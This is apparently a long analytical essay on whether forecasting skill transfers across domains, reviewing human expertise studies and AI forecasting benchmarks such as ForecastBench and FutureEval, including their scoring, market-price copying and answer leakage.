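Earlier experiments had put professionals into laboratory games that resembled their work, with contradictory results. Green and colleagues describe two studies of chess grandmasters playing the "centipede game", in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or to let a shared pot grow. If both players reason backwards from the last turn, the first player should stop at once. In one study all 26 grandmasters did so against other grandmasters, and in the other none of the 16 did. The game is not much like chess, because both players can gain by cooperating. Two teams used a card game to test whether professional footballers could be unpredictable, and their results also conflicted. Green and colleagues note in an earlier draft that professional poker players did not apply this skill in the laboratory, although their living depends on it more obviously.

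Such experiments can also mislead if the participants lack the skill even in their own field, as may have happened in a study of construction executives. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the winner tends to be whoever made the most optimistic estimate, so a sensible bidder allows for this. The executives bid for contracts professionally but made as little allowance in the laboratory as undergraduates did. The first explanation was that their skill hadn't transferred. Later interviews suggested that they didn't have the skill at work either, because they could amend or cancel an unprofitable bid after winning. An experiment on transfer therefore has to show first that participants have the skill in the original domain, as Green and colleagues did by measuring the analysts' consistency in basketball.

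### Chess lessons and general ability

Practice in one demanding activity might improve forecasting in every domain if it improved thinking in general. Chess is the usual candidate for such an activity. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players outscore non-players on tests of cognitive ability by about half a standard deviation, and that stronger players score higher than weaker ones. This could be because chess improves cognitive ability, or because people with higher ability are more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

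Sala and Gobet pooled experiments that gave children chess lessons, music lessons, or training in working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time). Children who learned chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. But nearly all the chess studies gave the other children no extra activity, and children may do better on tests simply because an activity is new and exciting. The one chess study that gave the other children an alternative activity found an advantage of only 0.10. For music, the advantage was 0.25 over no activity and 0.03 over an alternative one. For working-memory training, it was 0.18 and 0.05.

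Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by about 0.45 standard deviations against either comparison group. Practice therefore helped with similar tasks but hardly at all with less similar ones. None of these experiments involved forecasting, and all the participants were children or young adolescents. They are useful here mainly as a warning about selection. If strong chess players turned out to forecast elections well, the reason could be that both activities attract able people.

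The psychology of expertise fits this result. According to *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), chess masters who glance at a board remember it far better than novices if the position could occur in a real game, but their memory for randomly placed pieces is ordinary. Much of their seemingly powerful general memory is a large stock of familiar patterns.

### People trained to be calibrated

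Calibration seems more likely to transfer, since it concerns how people use numbers rather than what they know. In the late 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff trained 24 people on sets of 200 general-knowledge questions, giving them personal feedback on their calibration after each set. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 of them between three months and a year later. They compared this group with 12 untrained people and eight "experts", researchers and assistants familiar with the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves.

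Each participant answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that their answer was right.

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |
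| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 = ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The training appears to have lasted. The trained group had the smallest calibration error and claimed certainty less than half as often as the untrained group. The experts had never taken the training, but they had read that people are overconfident, and they overcorrected. An earlier group of similar psychologists and assistants, who knew nothing about calibration, had been severely overconfident. Reading about overconfidence therefore seems to have changed how people answered.

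The last row of the table shows a limit to this success. The researchers split the questions into an easier half, on which people were right 81% of the time, and a harder half, on which they were right 58% of the time. Ideally, a person's average confidence would also differ by about 23 points between the halves. The trained group's confidence differed by only 30% of that amount, no better than the untrained group's. They had learned how confident to be on questions of one typical difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that this group may have done well only because the test happened to be about as hard as the questions they had trained on.

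Such a person could lose calibration by changing subject. Suppose someone is right 67% of the time and says 67% on average, then moves to a field where they are right only 55% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.30, their confidence moves 0.30 points for each point of change in accuracy, so it falls by less than 4 points, to about 63%, and they are 8 points overconfident. In an easier field, where they were right 80% of the time, they would be 9 points underconfident. The experiment could not show whether this happens between real domains, because it tested people on the kind of question they had practised.

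### Superforecasters on laboratory problems

The main evidence in favour of transfer comes from people who had already forecast well in the geopolitical tournament. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave laboratory problems to superforecasters, regular forecasters from the same tournament, and undergraduates with no forecasting experience. The first survey had 340 participants, including 173 superforecasters, and the second had 343, including 67 superforecasters.

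In one problem, people estimate the chance that a 40-year-old woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram in routine screening. Of women her age who are screened, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 screened women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, while about 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. Her chance of having cancer is therefore 8 in 103, or just under 8%, but many people answer that she probably has it. To get this right, a person must keep the low base rate in mind after hearing the vivid evidence of a positive test.

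| Share answering correctly | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram problem | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| A similar problem about HIV tests | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Choosing the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declining a test that could not change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |

Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every kind of task. They also distinguished more sharply between phrases such as "almost impossible" and "almost certain" when asked to turn them into numbers. On the mammogram problem and four others like it, superforecasters who got the answer wrong usually missed by about as much as everyone else. This suggests that they did better because they knew and applied a rule rather than because they had a better rough sense of the answer.

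The survey compared performance across tasks but not across forecasting domains, because its problems required no predictions and supplied every number needed to answer them. The groups also differed in much besides forecasting skill. All the forecasters had degrees, unlike the undergraduates. The regular forecasters had worked alone without training in probability, whereas the superforecasters had worked in elite teams.

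Mellers and colleagues did not control for intelligence, which could improve both forecasting and performance on the laboratory puzzles. The figures they cite allow a rough check. Intelligence correlated at 0.23 with accuracy in the tournament and, in a separate study of students, at 0.28 with the kind of logical consistency that these puzzles measure. If intelligence were the only link between accuracy and consistency, the two would correlate at about 0.23 × 0.28, or 0.06. Better tests would raise that figure somewhat. But a combined score on the laboratory tasks correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. Comparing an elite with everyone else inflates such correlations, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.06, but the difference is large enough to suggest that something besides intelligence was involved. It could be training, education,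 or a willingness to work carefully through a puzzle.

### Accuracy from one season's questions to the next

If forecasters' past accuracy did not predict their later accuracy even within one field, there would be no stable skill to transfer. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, tested this in a later IARPA tournament. In 2018, 326 volunteers who had made at least five forecasts answered questions from a set of 188. Their accuracy on questions that resolved earlier had a correlation of 0.36 with their accuracy on those that resolved later, or 0.40 after adjusting for question difficulty and forecast timing. In 2019, with 547 paid participants and 398 questions, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.60. They may have been higher partly because the paid participants each answered more questions, which makes individual accuracy easier to measure.

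This study provides the best answer to the objection about intelligence. The volunteers took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge before they started. The test scores alone correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on a later set of questions. The best measure of past performance correlated at 0.41, and adding the test scores did not improve the prediction (0.39). The tests were most useful at the beginning, and past performance predicted better once about 20 questions had resolved.

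Forecasters may stay accurate partly because they keep putting in effort. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the best predictor of accuracy was how many forecasts a person had made, which largely reflects how often they revised their answers. A forecaster who checks the news every morning because they enjoy politics may not do the same for hydrogen prices or football injuries. If so, their skill would fail to transfer because they weren't interested enough in the new subject to keep up with it.

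The tournament covered varied subjects, including Mexico's presidential election, the price of gold, and whether the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Nobody could be a specialist in all of them, so a good overall record required some breadth. But Himmelstein and colleagues split the questions by date, not by subject, so we can't tell from the correlations whether the people who did well on elections also did well on gold. All the questions were also on the same website, were scored the same way, and had horizons of weeks or months.

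### Why a change of domain is hard

Experience can mislead even a careful person in the wicked environments that Hogarth described, because past cases differ systematically from the ones to be predicted. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a shop manager who sells out and learns only that demand was at least as large as the stock. Suppose the manager orders 100 coats each season and demand alternates between 80 and 140. Sales then alternate between 80 and 100, averaging 90, while demand averages 110. In experiments of this kind, people underestimated demand even after training and with money at stake.

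Changing domains has the same effect as working in a wicked environment, even if each domain is a kind environment for people who stay in it. A rain forecaster's record of ten thousand checked forecasts is an excellent guide to tomorrow's rain. But it is a biased sample for predicting an election because none of its cases involve voters, and adding more rain forecasts wouldn't correct that bias.

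Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trustworthy intuition are a regular environment and enough chance to learn it. They lead to the same conclusion, because both must hold in each new field. Experience at bridge satisfies neither condition for Middle Eastern politics. Green and colleagues note that Kahneman and Klein warned against trusting expertise even in conceptually similar fields, and present the marbles as evidence of how narrowly expertise can apply.

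Forecasting skill may fail to transfer even between questions within the same profession. Larrick and Feiler point out that sports experts can set a point spread that matches the actual margins well over many games, but cannot reliably say which team will beat that spread. Financial analysts can value a company, but they can't predict changes in its share price for long, because the price already reflects what other analysts know. Experts who move from the first kind of question to the second lose nearly all their advantage, even though their subject, data and colleagues stay the same.

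When people forecast outside their own field, they may keep more of their confidence than their skill. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, information-technology professionals and undergraduates answered questions about the industry by giving ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. The professionals' best guesses were more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, and in both groups fewer than half of the ranges contained the true figure. People who don't notice that they have left their own field may keep giving narrow ranges even though their best guesses are no longer more accurate.

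### Habits, knowledge and rules of thumb

A good forecaster's skill has at least three components, and they should not travel equally well.

- General habits apply to any subject. They include starting from a base rate, updating in small steps as news arrives, and avoiding probabilities near 0% or 100% without very good evidence.
- Domain knowledge concerns how a particular part of the world works, such as which parties in a parliament will vote together or how a storm behaves over warm water.
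- Tuned rules of thumb are adjustments that people learn from repeated feedback and often can't explain. A rain forecaster might add ten points to the computer's figure whenever the wind comes off the sea.

General habits should transfer most widely. Domain knowledge should help only where two fields overlap. Rules tuned to a particular pattern should stop working as soon as that pattern changes, and they may do harm, because applying a rule feels the same to a forecaster whether or not it fits.

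The marbles experiment supports the prediction about tuned rules. The analysts could judge how the chances of winning single basketball games combine into the chance of winning a series, but most of them failed the simplest version of the same problem when it was posed with marbles. They had a feel for playoff series but no general method for combining probabilities. The calibration training also supports the prediction, if it taught people a level of confidence suited to questions of one difficulty.

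The racegoers' knowledge of horses didn't help them with shares until they were given a hint. Presumably, part of what they knew was a way of combining variables that wasn't specific to horses. Domain knowledge can therefore include something general that people don't recognise as general.

The most direct evidence on whether habits transfer comes from teaching them. Larrick and Feiler describe experiments in which short lessons on the law of large numbers, which explains why a large sample is a safer guide than a small one, improved people's reasoning about various everyday decisions. In other experiments, lessons on costs and benefits still helped a month later or in a different setting from the one used in the lessons. An hour of training also reduced overconfidence in the first IARPA tournament, whose questions covered many countries and subjects. These lessons taught explicit principles,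 which people can deliberately apply to new cases, whereas the basketball analysts had probably picked up their skill without putting it into words.

The evidence for transfer is stronger for some of the three habits than for others. Superforecasters' success on the mammogram problem is evidence that respect for base rates carries over to new material. Avoiding extremes also lasted, since the trained group rarely used 100%. Updating in small steps predicts accuracy on geopolitical questions, but none of these experiments tested it elsewhere, and it can hardly help when no news arrives until the end.

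Forecasters may also carry a habit into a domain where it makes them less accurate. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experts had learned to distrust high confidence and were too cautious even on questions they found easy. When they marked an answer to one of the easier questions as a pure guess, they were right 59% of the time. Similarly, superforecasters' tendency to expect little change helped them forecast hydrogen prices but may have hurt their forecasts of AI.

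Even the best forecasting habit requires domain knowledge. The mammogram problem gives the base rate, but real questions rarely do. Suppose that in a given year coups occur in 1% of all countries, 4% of poor countries, and 15% of countries that had one in the past three years. If a poor country has had a recent coup and has a new, popular government, a forecaster who knows to start from the base rate must still decide which number to use and how far to move from it. Larrick and Feiler suspect that a general expert in decision-making could help structure a problem and gather evidence in any field but would not know which evidence matters. They suggest pairing such a person with a specialist.

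### The experiment nobody has run

Apparently no study has followed the same people from forecasting sport or weather to forecasting geopolitics. Larrick and Feiler wrote in 2015 that researchers had hardly studied whether some people make better decisions across domains, and the later experiments described above still don't make this comparison. The evidence for transfer comes from geopolitical forecasters who did well on puzzles or on further geopolitical questions, while the evidence against it comes mainly from experts whose skill didn't carry over to puzzles or games.

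Such a study would need many more people than the marbles experiment had. Individual accuracy is hard to measure precisely, so even perfect transfer would not give a correlation of 1. In the 2019 tournament, people's accuracy on one half of the questions correlated at about 0.60 with their accuracy on the other half, and the correlation between two different domains is unlikely to be higher. If true skill at forecasting football correlated at 0.5 with true skill at forecasting politics, tests as reliable as those halves would show a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.30. A study would need about 85 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that correlation. With 31 people, the chance would be a little over one in three.

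Transfer of rank would be the easiest kind to test. To test calibration, researchers would have to include hard and easy questions in both domains, or a change in difficulty could be mistaken for a loss of skill. They would also need to measure intelligence and effort at the start. Finally, they would need to let people practise for several rounds in the new domain, because the basketball analysts learned part of the marbles task faster than beginners did.

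## What are AI forecasters tested on, and how do they score?

AI systems are convenient subjects for studying transfer because they can answer hundreds of questions about football and elections in a day, while collecting forecasts on both from the same people would take years. But we can interpret an AI system's scores only if we know which questions the tests include and which humans it is compared with.

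ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by Metaculus, test AI systems against top human forecasters on events that haven't happened yet.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench releases a new set of questions every two weeks, and AI teams have 24 hours to submit probabilities. A set now has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms where a crowd forecast already exists. The other half are dataset questions, like the one about protests in Niger. A program writes these from a template and a regularly updated data series. The AI system must answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, while a market question needs only one probability.

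The human forecasts date from July 2024. Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters 20 questions each, drawn at random from 200, and nine days to work on them. Each question received an average of eight forecasts, and the median counted as the superforecasters' answer. Their first Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.121 for 500 members of the public and 0.122 for the best AI model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

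The latest AI systems have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. ForecastBench therefore estimates how hard each question was and allows for it. For dataset questions, it treats the score of forecaster $i$ on question $j$ as a sum of two parts:

$$\text{Brier score}_{ij} = a_i + b_j + \text{noise}$$

Here $a_i$ is the forecaster's typical error and $b_j$ is the difficulty of the question. If an older AI model scored 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.20 on a set from 2026, the newer set looks harder by 0.05. Superforecasters who scored 0.10 in 2024 should then score 0.15 on the newer set, so a new system that scores 0.14 on it ranks above them.

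This calculation assumes that if questions are harder for the older model, they are harder for superforecasters by the same amount. It also assumes that the older model hasn't become worse as its knowledge went out of date. To limit error from the second assumption, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty a year after the model's training data ends. Comparing 2024 with 2026 therefore requires linking several models, and each link adds some error.

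For market questions, difficulty is simply the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price was 70%, a forecaster gave 80% and the event happened, the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

The leaderboard converts these results into the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. The conversion first adds back the market's average error, which changes as new questions settle. In April 2026, superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and the questions behind them had hardly changed. The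 newer questions had been harder for the market, and the increase in its average error lowered everyone's index.

### The July 2026 result

In early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best AI systems were about a year of progress behind superforecasters. By extending the trend, they projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity.

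The institute tested whether chance could explain the gap between each leading system and the superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two are equally accurate. It was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is near the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can't establish that superforecasters are better. This doesn't mean they are equal, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real gap. The superforecasters' market score, which is half of their overall score, is based on only 57 settled questions.

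Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about unusual events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions mostly by looking up figures and calculating base rates. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

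The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models, and then has another model weigh their reasoning. xAI used a much simpler method in an earlier round. It gave its Grok model the question and some search tools, ran it eight times, and averaged the answers.

The institute cautioned that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable as time passes, that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. Its tests also compare one human group with many AI systems, so some systems may rank above the humans by luck. If 20 systems were all truly worse than the superforecasters by one standard error, each would still have about a 16% chance of ranking above them. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one system did so would be 97%. The actual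 chance is lower because all 20 are compared with the same human score, but ranking first among many entrants is still weak evidence that a system is better than the superforecasters.

The result also covers a shorter period than the full range of question horizons. Cassi's entry is labelled 10 May 2026. If it made its forecasts then, only the dataset questions with horizons of 7 and 30 days had settled by the mid-July announcement.

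The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published any results from it by early December. Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the institute, still cited the July comparison on 19 November.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

FutureEval asks professional forecasters and AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, the same questions in the same season, so the bots aren't compared with old human forecasts. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professionals forecast on 99 of them. Metaculus selected the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and compared their combined forecast with the professionals'. Because it chose the bots on separate questions, luck that helped a bot get selected did not carry over into the comparison.

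The score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. A score of −20 corresponds to the bots typically giving 57% to an outcome that the professionals gave 70%.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
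| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for summer 2026, from which the last interval in the table can be calculated. When the professionals forecast 70%, the data are compatible with bots forecasting anywhere from about 66% to 74%. This rules out a gap like the one in 2025, but not differences that would matter to someone betting on the forecasts.

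The narrower interval for spring 2026 shows that the bots' forecasts had also become more similar to the professionals'. The number of questions was almost the same as in the second quarter of 2025, but the typical difference between the teams on a single question fell from about 42 points to 18. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were by larger margins. Bots did worst on multiple-choice questions and beat the professionals on numerical ones, though Metaculus warns that these groups of questions are small.

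Individual professionals are still somewhat ahead of individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Combining forecasts from more bots helps only up to a point. In the summer, the top ten bots scored −0.26 as a team, but all 274 together scored −12.08, because the weaker bots pulled the median away from the best forecasts.

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, a more popular contest that is open to anyone, but they can't win prizes. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won the Cup for the first time in 2026. A few weeks earlier, a bot called laertes had led the summer Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such successes to exhibition matches, even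 though de Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose AI finished third in the spring Cup.

Cup results warrant caution because a Cup has only about 50 or 60 questions and rewards forecasting early and on many questions, which a bot can do with almost no effort. Metaculus (2026) reports that one of its own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, within the top 3%. But only 54 entrants forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, in the bottom half.

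### What the questions are about

ForecastBench draws questions as evenly as possible from its sources. If the five data sources contribute equally to the dataset half, a typical set looks like this.

| Source | Approximate share | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 10% | Number of protests or battles in a country |
| FRED | 10% | Interest rates and other economic series |
| Yahoo! Finance | 10% | Share prices |
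| DBnomics | 10% | Other public series, such as temperatures |
| Wikipedia | 10% | Regularly updated facts, such as a chess player's rating |
| Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative | 50% | Politics, war, business, technology, sport and more |

At least half of the questions are therefore about prices and other data series. Some market questions are similar, because anyone can look up the answer in a sports database or a climate record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites two of the institute's own examples, whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Two examples aren't enough to show how common such questions are. If they make up a third of the market half, about two-thirds of all questions are about prices, data series, sport or weather.

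Many of the remaining questions are nearly decided before anyone forecasts them. In about half of the settled market questions, the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. So market questions whose outcome is in real doubt make up only about a quarter of a typical question set. Le found that prices on political questions are too close to 50%, which suggests that some of these questions are even more certain than their prices imply.

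Long-run questions make up a larger share of the questions asked than of the answers scored. Three of ForecastBench's eight horizons for dataset questions are longer than a year, but no forecasts at those horizons have been scored, because the benchmark began in July 2024 and the first three-year forecasts can't settle before July 2027. Market questions can also have distant deadlines, like Harford's example about Putin in 2030. ForecastBench originally scored unsettled market questions against the latest crowd forecast, which gives an early estimate of accuracy only if the crowd forecasts distant events well.

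All FutureEval questions must settle within about a season, so none are long-run. Its subjects are broader, with 17 categories listed by Metaculus, including geopolitics, law, health, space, cryptocurrencies and AI. Typical questions from spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March. A forecaster can research both from recent filings and news, and neither requires a view about what AI will do to the world. But the OpenAI question, unlike a templated question about share prices, is about a single decision with no close precedent, so questions with short horizons don't always belong to closed domains.

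Other live tests have similar limits. Prophet Arena uses questions from prediction markets, where sport makes up much of the trading, and FutureX tests AI systems on events due within days. Both can score thousands of forecasts quickly because they leave out questions that take years to settle. They probably score almost no strategic questions with long horizons.

### Is the human comparison fair?

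Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts collected in 2024. The objection has some merit even if the statistical adjustment is unbiased, because human forecasters have better tools now than they did then. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Superforecasters using current AI systems would probably do better than the 2024 group, though such a test would no longer compare humans with machines.

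FutureEval is the best evidence against this objection. Its professionals are forecasting now, can use current tools and answer the same questions as the bots, yet they are only a fraction of a point ahead. When Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that professionals had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin", this covered the four comparisons up to mid-2025, before the two near-ties of 2026.

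Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although discussion improves accuracy. This is about half right, because Karger and colleagues asked for individual forecasts first, then halfway through the nine days let the superforecasters see each other's forecasts and reasoning and discuss every question. However, the superforecasters couldn't keep updating for months as they did in the IARPA tournament, and Karger and colleagues took a plain median of their answers, without the adjustments that had helped the Good Judgment Project.

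FutureEval has a similar limit. It takes the median of its ten professionals, and Metaculus (2026) does not require anyone in the tournament to update a forecast. AI companies can tune how their systems combine several answers. Both tests compare single probabilities given at one time, rather than the best human method with the best AI method. This is closer to how most people would use an AI forecaster than to how a team of superforecasters works for a client.

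Good Judgment would prefer a competition with continual updates, a range of horizons and questions chosen by decision-makers. Such a contest would be more informative about performance on strategic questions, but its longest questions would still take years to score.

Some superforecasters have raised doubts about the questions too. In a survey that Good Judgment quotes, they said that data-heavy subjects such as weather, sport and finance favour AI systems because they can collect and process so much information. De Neufville accepts this but thinks that ability is a real advantage. Preseen's AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because they don't have time for such work.

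### Do AI systems beat the market prices they see?

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. An AI system could copy this price and get a good score without doing any forecasting. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

In a forum analysis titled *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tried to measure how much the systems add, using about 423,000 forecasts on settled market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries with enough forecasts did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, though two came close.

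| | Adjusted score (negative = better than the market) | 95% interval | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for the superforecasters and Cassi, since others had publicly singled them out three weeks earlier. This argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's point of comparison from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for scoring highly on many of the same questions. Testing the best of hundreds on the data that made it look best exaggerates the evidence.

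The basic premise of the analysis agrees with ForecastBench's published method. Karger and colleagues include the crowd forecast in the question sets. They also replace a missing answer to a market question with the crowd forecast on the due date, so that nobody gains by just collecting prices from the platforms. In their 2024 results, having the crowd forecast improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.136 to 0.122.

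The analysis compared entries with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in the question set and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. It therefore did not quite test its headline claim, that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price they were shown. An entry that copied the older price exactly would score worse than the newer one, and over thousands of questions the difference could become statistically significant. Dominus later gives a fairer comparison, in which copying the older price would earn 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026, and 75% of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than that. Most AI forecasters therefore still fail to improve on the price they are shown, though the majority is smaller than the headline claim suggests.

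ForecastBench also runs its own standard models with and without the market price. Without it, they score 51.5, barely above the 50 they would get by answering 50% every time. With it, they score 68.1, which is still below the score for copying the price. These models can't search for news, so we can't tell from this comparison how Cassi's system would do without prices. But Cassi has said that when its system's forecast on a market question differs much from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. In an earlier round, this step improved the score by almost 0.01, more than half of the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters at the time.

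A sensible forecaster should take account of a good crowd forecast such as a market price, and someone who wants the best available number doesn't care where it comes from. The superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. But a system that starts from a good price and improves it slightly may have little to offer on a question that no market covers, such as whether the United States and China will sign a treaty to slow down AI.

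FutureEval is a partial test, because Metaculus writes the questions itself and hides the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, Cassi's bot scored lower there than all ten individual professionals, although its average was within the margin of error of several of them. The bots may also find related prices elsewhere on the web. But copying alone does not easily explain the near-tie between the teams, because few of the 99 questions probably had an exact equivalent on a betting exchange.

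Good Judgment also reports a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market, and its explanations show that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". According to Good Judgment, Superforecasters beat the market. In September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. But there are only about eight such decisions a year, and a forecast of 100% scores only slightly better than one in the low 90s if it is right and gets the worst possible Brier score if it is wrong.

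### Leaked answers and other pitfalls

Many claims that AI has matched the best human forecasters rely on backtesting, in which a system "predicts" events that have already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) explains how the answers can leak into such tests. The model may have learned the outcome in training, because its developers' stated cutoff date is unreliable. A search restricted to old articles may return a page that someone edited later. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a test from 2026 includes only settled questions, and one asks whether something will happen by 2040, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be settled until 2040.

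Metaculus describes one system that had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system led only after its developers applied a statistical correction to its probabilities but not to the crowd's, and the result did not hold up on other questions. Metaculus also describes the AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it live against market prices, but 64 questions were too few to show which was better.

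Telling a model to ignore information it already has doesn't help much. Metaculus cites an experiment in which models told to ignore an outcome had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that had not been exposed to it.

ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid leaked answers by asking about the future, but Paleka and colleagues describe problems that also affect live tests, including reliance on human forecasts such as market prices, an unrepresentative choice of questions, and correlated questions that reward bold bets. Suppose 30 questions in a contest all depend on whether a war ends. A system that gives all of them extreme probabilities will finish near the top or near the bottom, which is a good gamble if the contest rewards only the top places. If many systems enter, one that happened to choose the right side may well win.

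Even an honest system can benefit from such correlations. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice on average, but it will improve dozens of answers at once in a quiet season and worsen dozens in a season of wars and market crashes. The 99 questions that Metaculus used in spring 2026 all settled within the same few months, so the published interval probably understates the uncertainty about the gap between bots and professionals.

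## Does an AI forecaster's skill carry across domains?

The overall scores on ForecastBench and FutureEval average over prices, elections, wars and sport, so they don't show whether a system that forecasts one of these subjects well also forecasts the others well. The most direct test so far compares models' accuracy in a computer game, which is a very closed domain, with their accuracy on real data.

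### Forecasting a strategy game

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had language models forecast 11 games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, discover technologies, collect gold and fight wars. For each game, the models received a report on the situation at turn 60, with about 300 lines of text and six maps. The report listed each civilization's gold, cities, technologies and army, showed how these had changed since the first turn, and recorded events such as changes of government. In one game, a civilization called the Komi had 19 cities, while two of its four rivals had lost all their territory.

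The model then answers questions about every 30th turn from turn 90 to turn 270. Its answers to 4,655 yes/no questions, such as whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, receive Brier scores. Another 2,310 questions ask for a number. For these, the model gives five values, starting with one that it estimates the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below, and the score rewards ranges that are narrow and close to the result. The researchers get the answers immediately by running the rest of the game, and no model can find the outcome in its training data or copy a market price.

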